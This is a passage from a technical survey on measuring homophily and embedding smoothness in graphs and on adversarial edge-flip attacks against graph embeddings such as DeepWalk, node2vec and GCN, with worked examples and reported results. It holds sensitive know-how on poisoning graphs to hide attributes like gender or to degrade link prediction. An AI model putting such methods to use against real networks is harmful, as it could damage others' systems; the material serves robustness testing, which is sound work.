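| θ | 2.211 | 1.225 | 0 |
| Node homophily | 0.889 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Edge homophily | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Class homophily | 0.714 | 0 | 0 |
| Adjusted homophily | 0.714 | 0 | −1 |
| Unbiased homophily | 0.714 | 0 | −1 |
| Label informativeness | 0.408 | 0 | 1 |

LI is the only score that is lowest at the octahedron and high on both sides of it. Adjusted and unbiased homophily are 0 at the octahedron and change sign past it, so their distance from 0 is a useful warning. Class homophily is the same for the octahedron and the complete bipartite graph. Lim and colleagues accept this because they think non-homophilous graphs differ in too many ways to be sorted by one number.

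θ is closely related to node homophily. θ²/n is the average of the squared h_v, which equals the squared node homophily plus the variance of h_v. Two separate copies of the same graph therefore have a θ that is √2 times as large, and anyone comparing graphs of different sizes should use θ/√n, which runs from 0 to 1.

An attacker is unlikely to overshoot on Cora, where edge homophily is 0.81 and adjusted homophily is 0.77. Bringing adjusted homophily down to 0 with cross-label additions alone would take roughly four times as many new edges as the graph already has, far beyond any budget in this literature. Overshooting is easier when there are two classes of unequal size. In a network of GitHub users that Platonov and colleagues include, where the label is web or machine-learning developer, edge homophily is 0.85 but adjusted homophily is only 0.38. Adding cross-label edges equal to about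 31% of the existing edges would bring adjusted homophily to 0, and any further additions would start to reveal the label again.

### What a good score should satisfy

Platonov and colleagues list five properties that make a homophily score comparable across datasets.

1. Full agreement: the score takes one fixed maximum whenever every edge joins equal labels, and only then.
2. Full disagreement: it takes one fixed minimum whenever no edge does, and only then.
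3. Constant baseline: on large graphs wired without regard to labels, it is close to one fixed value, whatever the number and sizes of the classes.
4. Tolerance of empty classes: adding a label that no node has changes nothing.
5. Monotonicity: adding a same-label edge raises the score, and adding a cross-label edge lowers it, except where it is already at its limit.

| Score | Full agreement | Full disagreement | Constant baseline | Empty classes | Monotone |
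|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Node homophily | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Class homophily | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Adjusted homophily | yes | no | yes | yes | only when high enough |
| Unbiased homophily | yes | nearly always | yes | yes | nearly always |
| θ | no, √n | yes | no | yes | no |

The last row follows from the formula for θ. For instance, removing a1–a2 from the bridged triangles leaves θ unchanged, which breaks monotonicity. Node homophily breaks monotonicity in the same way. Mironov and Prokhorenkova's summary table lists it as monotone, but an example in their paper shows that it is not.

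The threshold for adjusted homophily always lies below 0.5, so the problem affects graphs with weak homophily or none. In an eleven-edge example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, two classes have one internal edge each and eight edges between them, and the remaining edge joins two other classes. Deleting that remaining edge should raise homophily because it connects different labels, but it lowers the adjusted score from −0.404 to −0.6.

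These differences affect how graphs rank in practice. Mironov and Prokhorenkova drew 1,000 pairs of molecules from a chemistry dataset and compared which molecule in each pair was more homophilous under different measures. Edge and adjusted homophily ranked the same molecule higher in 73% of the pairs. On another molecular dataset, edge and class homophily did so in only 30%. Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) respond to such disagreement in *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* by reporting five measures side by side.

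A single score can have all the properties on undirected graphs. Unbiased homophily does, though it needs an additional term to satisfy them without exception. Mironov and Prokhorenkova proved that no score can have them all on directed graphs, such as networks of who follows whom.

The proof needs only small examples. Suppose accounts in class A follow others but are never followed, and accounts in classes B and C are followed but follow no one. If someone redraws the edges at random while keeping each account's follower and following counts, every edge still runs from A to B or C. The graph already looks randomly wired, so the constant baseline requirement means it must score the baseline value. It also has no same-label edges, so the full disagreement requirement means it must score the minimum. But a randomly wired graph with same-label edges must also score the baseline value, and that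 score must be above the minimum, which is a contradiction.

Monotonicity also conflicts with the constant baseline. Suppose a graph has two classes whose nodes are linked at random, both within and between the classes. It also has a third class whose nodes only follow others and a fourth whose nodes are only followed, and their edges are random too. All edges of the third and fourth classes join nodes with different labels, so monotonicity requires the score to rise when those edges are deleted. But the remaining edges are still random, so the constant baseline requires the score to stay the same.

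Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest leaving the score undefined in the first case. For the second, they suggest replacing monotonicity with a rule that randomly redrawing some edges must move the score towards its baseline. Until someone works this out, a tester can convert a follow network to undirected edges before scoring it, and should report the conversion.

### Unequal classes

The constant baseline matters most for problems like spam, where one class is rare. If 2% of accounts are spam and links form independently of the label, the expected edge homophily is 0.98² + 0.02² = 0.96, so the score can be high even when links carry no information about which accounts are spam. Among real datasets, the two-class benchmark Questions has an edge homophily of 0.84 but an adjusted homophily of 0.02.

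θ has the same weakness. With 2% spam and large neighbourhoods, θ/√n is 1 when the two groups never mix and about 0.97 when they mix completely. Nearly all of the score's range lies beyond the point where the label is already hidden. One remedy is to shuffle the labels over the nodes many times, leave the edges alone, and see where the real θ falls among the shuffled ones. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, list a test of this kind among 16 homophily measures.

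Saxena and colleagues also call the assortativity coefficient severely biased when groups differ in size, while Platonov and colleagues recommend it under the name of adjusted homophily. Both are right, because the coefficient's constant baseline fixes the score only for random wiring. The effect of a given preference for linking within a label can still depend on group sizes. Suppose two nodes are twice as likely to link if they share a label. Adjusted homophily is then 0.33 with two equal classes but 0.13 with a 90:10 split. Unbiased homophily is 0.33 in both cases.

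Unbiased homophily therefore seems the better choice for a rare class, with one serious exception. If spam accounts never link to each other, p(k, k) is 0 for the spam class, and with two classes the score is exactly −1, even if spam and genuine accounts rarely connect. Mironov and Prokhorenkova say that this case is rare in real datasets. It may be less rare in fraud detection, where fraudsters seldom connect to other fraudsters, according to Platonov and colleagues.

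### How well the scores predict accuracy

Platonov and colleagues tested adjusted homophily and LI on graphs built so that the two scores could vary separately. They generated ten graphs for each of 208 combinations of the scores, each graph with 1,000 nodes in four classes and node features from Cora. They trained four types of graph neural network on these graphs, with 100 runs per combination. They also used versions of Cora and CiteSeer with cross-label edges added in set patterns, and artificial community networks from the LFR generator. The table shows each score's rank correlation with accuracy, as a range across the four models. A correlation of 1 means that the score and accuracy rise together, and 0 means no relation.

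| Graphs | Adjusted homophily | Label informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, four classes | 0.05 to 0.19 | 0.76 to 0.93 |
| Cora with added edges | −0.31 to −0.23 | 0.72 to 0.79 |
| CiteSeer with added edges | −0.54 to −0.19 | 0.51 to 0.80 |
| LFR community networks | 0.68 to 0.79 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The Cora and CiteSeer rows are the closest to an attack. Adding cross-label edges lowers homophily, but if each class links mainly to one particular other class, a model trained on the edited graph can learn that pattern. θ does not depend on which of the other classes a new neighbour belongs to, so two sets of flips can lower it equally but cause very different amounts of damage. A tester who runs VIKING on more than two classes should check the class table p(k, l) of the edited graph to see whether the new edges form a pattern.

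LI is less useful on natural graphs than these results suggest, because the two scores seldom diverge there. Most of the heterophilous datasets that Platonov and colleagues measured have an LI close to 0. An exception is *roman-empire*, a graph of words labelled by grammatical role, which has an edge homophily of 0.05 and an LI of 0.11. Platonov and colleagues also did not test DeepWalk or related methods.

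Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *When Design Rules Break*, tested on 24 existing datasets whether LI predicts how much a graph neural network gains from summing the vectors of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them. On 16 datasets, mostly standard benchmarks, the rank correlation between LI and this gain was 0.885. Over all 24 it was 0.51, hardly better than the 0.46 for edge homophily. Five Facebook friendship networks from US colleges, with gender as the label, accounted for the drop. Their LI is at most 0.01, yet the summing model predicted gender with an accuracy of 0.78 to 0.81 on four of them. On CiteSeer, with an LI of 0.45, the same model reached 0.61. CiteSeer has six classes instead of two, so the accuracies are not directly comparable, but the Facebook results show that a model can still predict a label whose LI is near 0.

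### Many neighbours, and neighbours of neighbours

LI measures how informative a single neighbour's label is, so it can be low in a dense network even when a node's neighbours together give much stronger evidence of its label. With two equal classes and an edge homophily of 0.55, LI is only 0.007. But if a node has 81 neighbours, each independently sharing its label with probability 0.55, the probability that most of them share its label is about 82%.

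The genders of a person's friends are not independent, and on Facebook the variation between people matters more than homophily for predicting gender. Altenburger and Ugander (2017) studied 97 college networks in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*. Gender homophily was slight, and a majority vote among direct friends predicted gender poorly. In every network, however, the share of same-gender friends varied more from person to person than chance would explain. Some people mostly befriend women and others mostly men, regardless of their own gender. Two friends of such a person are likely to share a gender, even if it differs from that person's. A vote among friends of friends predicted gender considerably better than a vote among direct friends.

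Four separate squares are an extreme case. One has four A nodes, one has four B nodes, and in the other two the labels alternate around the square. Half of the 16 edges join equal labels, LI is 0, and every score in the three-graph table except θ has the same value as on the octahedron. Yet opposite corners of a square always share a label, so anyone who looks two steps away can predict the labels of all 16 nodes. θ/√n is 0.71 here and 0.5 on the octahedron because θ includes the variance of h_v.

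*Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) notes that one graph often contains both homophilic and heterophilic neighbourhoods, which a single ratio can obscure. If an attacker adds 5% more edges to Cora, all between nodes with different labels, edge homophily falls from 0.81 to 0.77 regardless of which nodes the edges join. An attack that concentrates on low-degree nodes therefore gets the same score as one that picks cross-label pairs at random, but a histogram of h_v before and after the attack distinguishes them.

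Platonov and colleagues also define a version of LI that picks a random node and then one of its neighbours, so that every node counts equally whatever its degree. On *twitter-hate*, a network of users labelled by whether they post hateful messages, this version gives 0.51 and the edge-based version gives 0.23.

### Missing labels and attributes that move

All these scores can use only edges with labels at both ends. If a random 10% of the nodes have labels, only about 1% of the edges can be scored, or 80 edges on Cora. The standard training split of PubMed, a citation network, has 60 labelled nodes out of 19,717, and the expected number of edges among them is 0.4. Sharma and Sharma could not get a usable LI from that split.

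Predicted labels can replace missing true labels, but they can bias the result. *Going beyond accuracy* (2020) gives the example of a method that infers gender from first names and labels everyone called "Leslie" a woman. If most people called Leslie in one community are men, the errors are concentrated in that community and distort the homophily estimate. A tester should therefore score the clean and the edited graph with the same true labels.

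Structural attributes such as degree cause a different problem, because an edge flip changes the attribute itself. Gupta and Chakraborty say that their framework also works for such attributes. Every node of the octahedron has degree 4, so an attacker who wanted to hide degree would have succeeded completely. But because every node now has the same degree as its neighbours, θ computed from the current degrees is √6, its maximum, while adjusted homophily and LI are both undefined (0/0). Using degrees saved from the clean graph avoids this, but those degrees may no longer match the attacked graph. For a structural attribute, the tester should recompute the values after the attack and report how much they still vary.

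### Which score to report

| Purpose | Score |
|---|---|
| Checking that a VIKING implementation works | θ before and after, with θ/√n and a histogram of h_v |
| Seeing whether edits hide a label or reverse it | LI together with the sign of adjusted homophily |
| Comparing datasets with different classes | Adjusted homophily, with edge homophily for reference |
| Two classes of very different size | Unbiased homophily, if both classes have internal edges |
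| Dense social networks | Accuracy of a majority vote among neighbours, and among neighbours of neighbours |
| A structural attribute | Its spread, recomputed on the edited graph |

The scores need to be computed on the graph under test, because published values for the same dataset can differ. For *snap-patents*, a patent citation network, Lim and colleagues report an edge homophily of 0.073 and Platonov and colleagues report 0.22, with almost the same number of edges. No score in the table can support a claim that an embedding has lost a label, so that claim requires a probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors to see whether it can still recover the label.

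## Measuring similarity of features and embeddings

Label homophily scores require a known label at both ends of an edge. If labels are unknown, or if the attribute is a vector, such as the words of a paper, a tester can measure how similar the vectors of linked nodes are. The same formulas apply to input features (x_v for node v) and learned embeddings (z_v). A tester should report the two separately, because the same attack can make linked nodes less alike in their features and more alike in their embeddings.

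### Comparing features across edges

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, study attackers who add nodes to a graph without knowing all the labels. They define node-centric homophily as the cosine similarity between a node's features and a weighted sum of its neighbours' features. Writing it g_v, since h_v already stands for local homophily:

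r_v = Σ x_u / √(d_u·d_v), summed over the neighbours u of v, and g_v = (r_v · x_v) / (‖r_v‖·‖x_v‖).

The cosine does not depend on vector length, so the factor √d_v cancels. The neighbours' degrees remain as weights, so a neighbour of degree 100 counts a tenth as much as a neighbour of degree 1.

A simpler measure is the average squared difference across the m edges:

s = (1/m) · Σ ‖x_u − x_v‖², summed over edges.

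The six-node graphs from the previous section show how the two measures behave. Let every A node have the features (1, 0) and every B node (0, 1). In the bridged triangles, a3 has two A neighbours of degree 2 and one B neighbour of degree 3, so r = (2/√6, 1/3) = (0.816, 0.333) and g = 0.926. The four nodes away from the bridge have g = 1. One of the seven edges joins an A node to a B node, and the squared difference across it is 2, so s = 2/7 = 0.286. In the octahedron, half of each node's neighbours are in the other class, so every g_v is 0.707 and s = 1. With one-hot class features like these, s = 2(1 − h_edge), where h_edge is edge homophily.

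*Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) analyses s at a single node, using features that are a noisy version of the class. They show that s rises when the node gains a neighbour from another class or loses one from its own. As with θ, removing a neighbour has no effect if all the node's neighbours share its class. When they attacked real datasets, s rose with the share of edges changed.

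### When a stronger attack raises homophily

Node-centric homophily can also rise under attack. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked models in which a node can draw on every node in the graph, not just its neighbours. In some of their experiments, the models had to predict whether a news item was fake from its tree of retweets. The attacker could attach real users from other trees but could not change anyone's features. On a dataset of celebrity news, a budget of 10% of the edges cut the accuracy of one model, Graphormer, from 98% to 38%. Yet larger budgets raised the measured homophily for most of the models, the exception being Polynormer, whose highest homophily values fell slightly.

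Foth and colleagues suggest that the users' features were already very similar, so adding edges meant averaging over more users with similar features. A small calculation supports this. Suppose each user's features are the sum of a part that everyone shares and an independent personal part of equal length. The cosine between a user and a single neighbour is then about 0.5. The cosine between a user and the average of four neighbours is about 0.63, even though each neighbour is no more similar to the user, because the neighbours' personal parts partly cancel.

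This attack adds nodes at prediction time, and the models classify whole graphs, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about edge flips on a citation network. But any edit that adds neighbours with broadly similar features has the same averaging effect, so a stable or rising g_v is not evidence that an attack has failed.

### Two opposite meanings of "smoothness"

Yang and colleagues call s "feature smoothness", so in their paper more smoothness means linked nodes are less alike. *Measuring and Improving the Use of Graph Information in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) uses the term the same way. In *Model Degradation Hinders Deep Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a higher "smoothness level" means nodes are more alike.

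Some papers use "smoothness" in its everyday sense but measure it with a number that falls as smoothness rises. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls features smoother when its smoothness term is smaller. The "smoothness metric value" in *Towards Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (2020) is the average distance between all pairs of nodes after scaling their vectors to equal length, and it also falls as the vectors become smoother. Readers therefore need to check the formula to interpret a statement that an attack "increased smoothness". The longer phrase "average squared difference across edges" avoids this ambiguity.

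### Averaging reverses the direction

A graph neural network averages features over edges, including those the attacker added. Suppose one layer gives each node the plain average of its own features and its neighbours', which is close to the weighted average a GCN uses. In the bridged triangles, a1 keeps (1, 0) and a3 gets (0.75, 0.25). In the octahedron, every A node gets (0.6, 0.4) and every B node gets (0.4, 0.6).

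| Average squared difference across edges | Bridged triangles | Octahedron | Complete bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | 0.286 | 1 | 2 |
| After one round of averaging | 0.143 | 0.040 | 0.5 |

From the bridged triangles to the octahedron, the difference in features more than triples while the difference in averaged vectors falls by 72%. *What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (2022) describes this as a problem for attackers, because connecting unlike nodes does more damage but a surrogate that averages over neighbours blurs the differences attackers need to find those nodes. In the complete bipartite graph, the difference in averaged vectors grows again because averaging nearly swaps the classes, giving the A nodes the vector (0.25, 0.75).

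A classifier trained on the averaged vectors can label all six nodes of the octahedron correctly despite the small difference between classes, since the first number is 0.6 for class A and 0.4 for class B. The classes differ because each node's average includes its own features. If the layer averaged over neighbours only, every node would get (0.5, 0.5) and a classifier could not distinguish the classes.

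### Dirichlet energy and over-smoothing

Dirichlet energy is the usual measure for learned vectors. The plain version adds up squared differences over the edges, and the degree-normalised version first divides each vector by the square root of the node's degree plus one:

E = Σ ‖z_u − z_v‖²

E_norm = Σ ‖z_u/√(d_u+1) − z_v/√(d_v+1)‖²

The added one accounts for the edge from each node to itself in a GCN. Published values can differ by a factor of two because some formulas count each edge once and others count it in both directions. *Analysis of Dirichlet Energies as Over-smoothing Measures* (Bison and Sperduti, 2025) gives a sum that counts each edge twice alongside a matrix formula that counts it once. The two forms of s in Yang and colleagues have the same mismatch.

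Researchers mostly use Dirichlet energy to study over-smoothing, in which repeated averaging makes all nodes' vectors alike. A common definition of over-smoothing requires a similarity measure to shrink exponentially towards zero from layer to layer. Adding edges between classes speeds up over-smoothing. After five rounds of plain averaging, the average difference between the two classes is 46% of its original size on the bridged triangles, but 0.03% on the octahedron.

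As a GCN over-smooths, each node's vector approaches the same vector multiplied by √(d_v+1), where d_v is the node's degree. Bison and Sperduti point out that only information about degrees then remains. An over-smoothed GCN can therefore hide a class label completely and still reveal degree, which matters if degree is the attribute under test.

The two energies are therefore zero for different node values. On the bridged triangles, if every node has the value 1, E is 0 and E_norm is 0.024. If each node v has the value √(d_v+1), E_norm is 0 and E is 0.287. The two energies are proportional when all nodes have the same degree. Kormann, Doerr and Lutzeyer (2026), in *Position*, recommend E_norm for GCNs and E for models whose averaging weights add up to 1 at each node, such as graph attention networks.

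Using plain E on a GCN also risks confusing over-smoothing with what Bison and Sperduti call over-shrinking, in which all vectors shrink to zero length. They applied the GCN's averaging step over up to 50 layers to the largest connected part of Cora, with no trained weights after the first layer. E_norm fell rapidly while the overall length of the vectors settled above zero, so the vectors had over-smoothed without over-shrinking.

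### Criticisms and alternatives

Dirichlet energy depends on scale. Multiplying every vector by 10 multiplies the energy by 100 without changing which nodes a classifier can separate. An embedding retrained on an attacked graph may well have longer or shorter vectors, so a tester should at least divide the energy by the total squared length. The energy also depends on the number of edges, because each edge an attacker adds also adds a term to the sum, even if no vector changes.

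In *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?*, Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025) add that the energy is informative only when it gets very close to zero, which rarely happens in trained networks of ordinary depth. They propose measuring rank instead, which is roughly the number of independent directions the vectors occupy. Let σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … be the singular values of the table of vectors, and let p_k be σ_k divided by the sum of all the singular values.

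- Numerical rank is (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁².
- Effective rank is exp(−Σ p_k log p_k).

Both equal 1 when all vectors lie on one line through the origin, and neither depends on scale.

Zhang and colleagues trained GCNs and graph attention networks on seven datasets at eight depths from 2 to 24 layers, ten times each. They then correlated the logarithm of each measure with accuracy. A measure that tracks harmful over-smoothing should fall when accuracy falls, so the correlation should be positive.

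| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | −0.72 |
| Dirichlet energy divided by total squared length | 0.40 |
| Average cosine distance across edges | 0.16 |
| Numerical rank | 0.84 |
| Effective rank | 0.91 |

Plain Dirichlet energy mostly rose as the deeper networks got worse. The rank measures did far better, but many things change together when a network gets deeper, so a high correlation over depth does not show that rank reflects information about the label. *Aggregation Dispersion* (2026) extended the comparison to 14 model configurations and 11 datasets. On average, a measure that needs no training, and so cannot depend on what the trained vectors contain, did about as well as the rank measures.

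Kormann and colleagues doubt that over-smoothing explains the loss of accuracy. In their tests, a GCN's accuracy on Cora fell from 77.1% with two layers to 36.0% with eight. GCNII, a variant that mixes the initial vectors back in at every layer, reached 76.3% with two layers and with 64. Preventing over-smoothing avoided this drop, but the extra layers did not improve accuracy. Kormann and colleagues suspect that distant nodes carry little information about the label.

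Guan and Shi (2025), in *Measuring Over-smoothing beyond Dirichlet energy*, object that the energy uses only first-order differences, those between direct neighbours. They split the vectors into patterns of variation over the graph. Each pattern has a strength C_k and an eigenvalue α_k, which with suitable degree weighting is at most 2. It is small if the pattern changes slowly from node to node and large if it alternates between neighbours. For n nodes, their measure of order m is

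(1/n) · Σ α_k^m · C_k².

Order 0 is the spread of the vectors around their mean, order 1 is Dirichlet energy, and order 2 compares each node with the average of its neighbours. Guan and Shi prove that on a connected graph all orders reach zero together, so they differ only before the collapse is complete. Higher orders look like a poor choice for attribute hiding, because under homophily a class label changes slowly over the graph, and raising the order m gives less weight to slow variation.

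*Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing* (2024) checks for rank collapse by measuring the distance between the feature matrix and a rank-one matrix built from its row and column with the largest norms. This is quicker than methods that compute singular vectors.

### Why a probe is still necessary

Embeddings can have low rank and still reveal a label. If every node in class A has the vector (1, 0) and every node in class B has (−1, 0), the rank is 1 and the classes are perfectly separate. *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) describes a related case in deep networks, where each class can first collapse to its own point, making the classes easier to separate even as all the vectors draw closer together.

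Vectors can also hide an attribute when they are not smooth at all. On the octahedron, DeepWalk hides the label by giving each A node the same vector as one B node. The three pairs have different vectors, and every edge joins nodes from different pairs, so adjacent nodes always have different vectors. The table compares these vectors with the averaged features on the same graph. The DeepWalk vectors use T = 1, b = 1 and three components.

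| Vectors on the octahedron | Average squared difference across edges ÷ average squared length | Numerical rank | Nodes a probe can label correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features after one round of averaging | 0.08 | 1.04 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepWalk | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3 of 6 |

The averaged features are similar to the damaged DeepWalk embedding in smoothness and rank, but they reveal every label, while the embedding reveals none. Testing whether an attribute has been removed therefore requires training a probe for it on the attacked vectors and comparing the probe's accuracy with guessing. The probe should include a non-linear classifier because a linear one can't separate the classes if, for example, one lies at both ends of a line and the other in the middle.

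## Choosing edits without a homogeneity score

If VIKING fails to damage an embedding, the embedding may be robust, or θ may be a poor guide to which edges matter. To distinguish these cases, a tester needs at least one attack that chooses edges differently. For DeepWalk, the obvious candidate is the spectral attack of Bojchevski and Günnemann, whose general form uses no labels.

### The loss behind the spectral attack

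A DeepWalk embedding keeps the K largest components of the matrix log(max(M, 1)) and discards the rest. The discarded part is the embedding's error, and its size depends only on the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of that matrix:

L = √(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + … + σ²ₙ).

This formula already assumes the best possible embedding of the edited graph, so an attacker can evaluate a set of flips without sampling walks or training vectors. This reduces the two nested optimisations to one, but the attacker would still have to recompute the singular values for every candidate flip, which is far too slow.

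Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two shortcuts, one of which follows the gradient of an approximate loss. It did badly because flipping an edge is not a small change. Over 20,000 random candidate flips on Cora, with K = 32, its correlation with the true loss was 0.11.

The other is a closed formula for the effect of a single flip. It starts from the numbers λ and vectors u that solve Au = λDu. These λ are the eigenvalues of the step matrix P, so the sum P + P² + … + P^T has eigenvalues λ + λ² + … + λ^T. Flipping the pair i, j changes each λ by approximately

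Δλ = w · (2uᵢuⱼ − λ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)),

where w is 1 for an addition and −1 for a removal. The formula requires each vector to be scaled so that the sum of dᵢuᵢ² is 1. Xu, Sun and colleagues, in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, state this condition explicitly, and an implementation that omits it will get the wrong sizes.

In the six-node graph of two bridged triangles, the second-largest eigenvalue is 0.795. Its eigenvector separates the classes, with entries of 0.315 at a1 and a2, 0.186 at a3, and the corresponding negative values at b1, b2 and b3. For adding the edge a1–b1, the formula gives Δλ = −0.198 − 0.158 = −0.356, which predicts a new eigenvalue of 0.440. The exact value is 0.577. For removing the bridge, it predicts 0.919, and the exact value is 1. The formula gets the direction of each change right but only approximates its size, because this graph has only seven edges. On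 Cora, over 5,000 random flips, the errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues.

With the new eigenvalues λ′, the attacker computes a surrogate for the loss:

L̃ = (vol(A) + 2w)/(T·b) · √(s²_{K+1} + … + s²ₙ), where s = |λ′ + λ′² + … + λ′^T| / d_min.

The values s are upper bounds on the singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, and d_min is the smallest degree in the edited graph. The surrogate also leaves out the logarithm, because no method exists to track how it changes the spectrum. The surrogate's correlation with the true loss was still 0.90, compared with 0.11 for the gradient version in the same test.

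The factor d_min can mislead anyone who checks an implementation on a toy graph. Removing a1–a2 from the bridged triangles lowers the smallest degree from 2 to 1, which by itself doubles every s. In a graph with several nodes of degree 1, the factor stays at 1 for almost every candidate and does not affect the ranking.

The candidate set is the same as VIKING's, which was borrowed from this attack. The attacker computes L̃ for each candidate and makes the f flips with the highest values. For additions, it worked better to first add random edges, several times f in number, and then use the surrogate to choose which of them to remove until f remained.

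### Aiming at one node

Bojchevski and Günnemann's general attack is not designed to hide any particular attribute, and they call classification accuracy only a proxy for its success. Their targeted attack is closer to hiding an attribute, but it requires labels.

To attack node t, the attacker trains ten logistic regressions on the clean vectors and considers only flips that touch t, because flips elsewhere did much less damage. For each flip, the attacker uses a second formula to estimate how the vectors u change, and from them the new vector of t. This formula contains a matrix inverse that is slow to compute, but it is the same for every flip, so the attacker computes it only once. The whole calculation takes a few minutes on the datasets tested. The attacker then uses the classifiers to compute the margin of t, which is the probability of its true class minus the highest probability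 of any other class. A negative margin means a wrong prediction. The attacker averages the margin over the ten classifiers and makes the f flips with the smallest averages.

This procedure does not require the label to be the one the operator predicts, so an attacker who wants to hide gender could train the classifiers on gender.

### What the spectral attack achieved

On PolBlogs, adding 6% more edges lowered classification performance by more than 23%, while removing edges did much less harm. On Cora, the general attack caused up to about 5% more damage than the strongest simple baseline. The targeted attack, which used d + 3 flips for a node of degree d, caused 77.89% of Cora's nodes to be misclassified, compared with 33.64% for random flips. Low-degree nodes were easier targets, and the baselines never succeeded on the highest-degree nodes.

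The attack also worked on methods it was not designed for. Bojchevski and Günnemann removed 500 edges, retrained each method on the edited graph and measured the change in F1, in percent. Their baseline chose which edges to remove by eigenvector centrality, which measures how well an edge is connected to other well-connected edges.

| Method retrained | Cora, spectral | Cora, baseline | CiteSeer, spectral | CiteSeer, baseline |
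|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk, by factorisation | −5.22 | −0.71 | −9.68 | −2.15 |
| DeepWalk, by skip-gram | −4.71 | −1.22 | −11.47 | −2.33 |
| node2vec | −3.48 | −0.64 | −10.24 | −1.01 |
| Spectral embedding | −4.57 | −0.51 | −4.57 | +0.38 |
| Label propagation | −8.95 | −2.69 | −6.27 | −3.15 |
| GCN | −2.33 | −0.64 | −8.61 | −1.40 |

The GCN figures look noisy. On Cora, the GCN's performance fell by 3.34 under the attack and 6.33 under the baseline with 250 removals, but by less in both cases with 500.

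A later test by Xu and colleagues contradicts these results. They ran the spectral attack with a budget of 10% of the edges on four networks and three victim models, and it did less damage than random flips in all twelve cases. On PolBlogs, the spectral attack lowered node2vec's macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) by 0.18 points, while random flips lowered it by 3.01. The mix of edits may explain this. Almost all pairs of nodes are unlinked, so random flips are nearly all additions, whereas a ranking that pools additions and removals may choose many removals, which do little damage on PolBlogs. A tester should run additions and removals separately, and try to reproduce the PolBlogs result before trusting an implementation.

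### Changing which links an embedding predicts

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, attacked link prediction by following a gradient through DeepWalk's factorisation. They treat edges as weights between 0 and 1. Given the context vectors, each node's own vector is a least-squares fit to its row of the matrix being factorised, so they can calculate how the vector changes when a matrix entry changes. The attacker adjusts the weights step by step, then adds the missing edges whose weights are closest to 1. Missing edges must start at a small weight, such as 0.001, because a weight of 0 passes no gradient.

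Their tests used as many non-edges as edges, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.5. On Cora, adding 300 edges chosen by the attack lowered DeepWalk's average precision from 0.917 to 0.503, while adding 300 random edges left it at 0.922. On CiteSeer, the same number of attack edges, about 8% of the graph's edges, lowered it from 0.940 to 0.433, which is worse than a random ranking. These results assume a very well-informed attacker, who optimised against the exact node pairs in the test set but did not edit those pairs directly.

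Deletions did much less damage here, and DeepWalk still scored 0.835 on Cora after 300 of them. But in Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack on link prediction, removing edges did more damage than adding them. Neither kind of edit is consistently more harmful, so a test of link prediction has to cover both.

Sun and colleagues also examined which edges the attack chose. To make two nodes look more similar, it mostly joined each of them to the other's neighbours. To lower overall performance, it added edges between communities. One network had 1,000 co-authors, half from machine learning and data mining and half from computer security. The attacker did not use these field labels, but 39 of the top 40 added edges spanned the two fields, compared with about half of all unlinked pairs.

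### Graph filters and contrastive losses

Many embedding methods amount to applying a filter, a matrix built from the edges that mixes each node's features with those of nodes nearby. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2020), in *A Restricted Black-Box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, attack the filter itself. Their method, GF-Attack, maximises

(sum of λ′ᵢ² over the discarded components) · (sum of ‖uᵢᵀX‖² over the same components),

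where λ′ᵢ and uᵢ are now the filter's eigenvalues and eigenvectors and X holds the node features. The attacker needs the graph, the features and the type of model, but no labels or predictions. For DeepWalk, X is just a scaled identity matrix, which leaves essentially the loss of the spectral attack.

With a single flip per target node, GF-Attack lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 7.06 points, and the targeted spectral attack lowered it by 3.62. Against DeepWalk, the spectral attack lowered accuracy slightly more on Cora (6.29 points against 5.31) and matched GF-Attack on CiteSeer, but GF-Attack did better on PubMed. GF-Attack took 12.8 seconds per target on CiteSeer, and the spectral attack took 147. Chang and colleagues choose flips assuming that the model's weights stay fixed after training on the clean graph, so the damage may differ if an operator retrains the model.

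STACK, the attack that Xu and colleagues propose, requires only the graph. It tries to change the filter as much as possible, whatever the filter is. To do that, it uses the eigenvalues of P after adding an edge from each node to itself, and maximises

| √(Σ λ′ᵢ^{2k}) − √(Σ λᵢ^{2k}) |,

where k is the number of steps that the filter covers. It makes one flip at a time, updates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors approximately, and recomputes them exactly when the errors grow too large.

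All the experiments use k = 1, for which a tester can compute the objective exactly from the degrees, without eigenvalues. The sum of λᵢ² equals the sum of 1/dᵢ² over nodes plus twice the sum of 1/(dᵢdⱼ) over edges, where the degrees count the added self-edges. STACK at k = 1 therefore uses no information about communities, and it generally favours flips around low-degree nodes.

With a 10% budget, STACK lowered a GCN's macro F1 on Cora by 5.3 points, while random flips lowered it by 2.0. For node2vec, the drops were 8.3 and 6.4 points on Cora and 3.8 and 3.0 on PolBlogs, so random flips would have done most of the damage anyway. Updating after each flip helped, since the drop for node2vec on Cora was only 5.8 points without updates or exact recomputation. Updates did not help the spectral attack, but this result is a reason to try them in VIKING.

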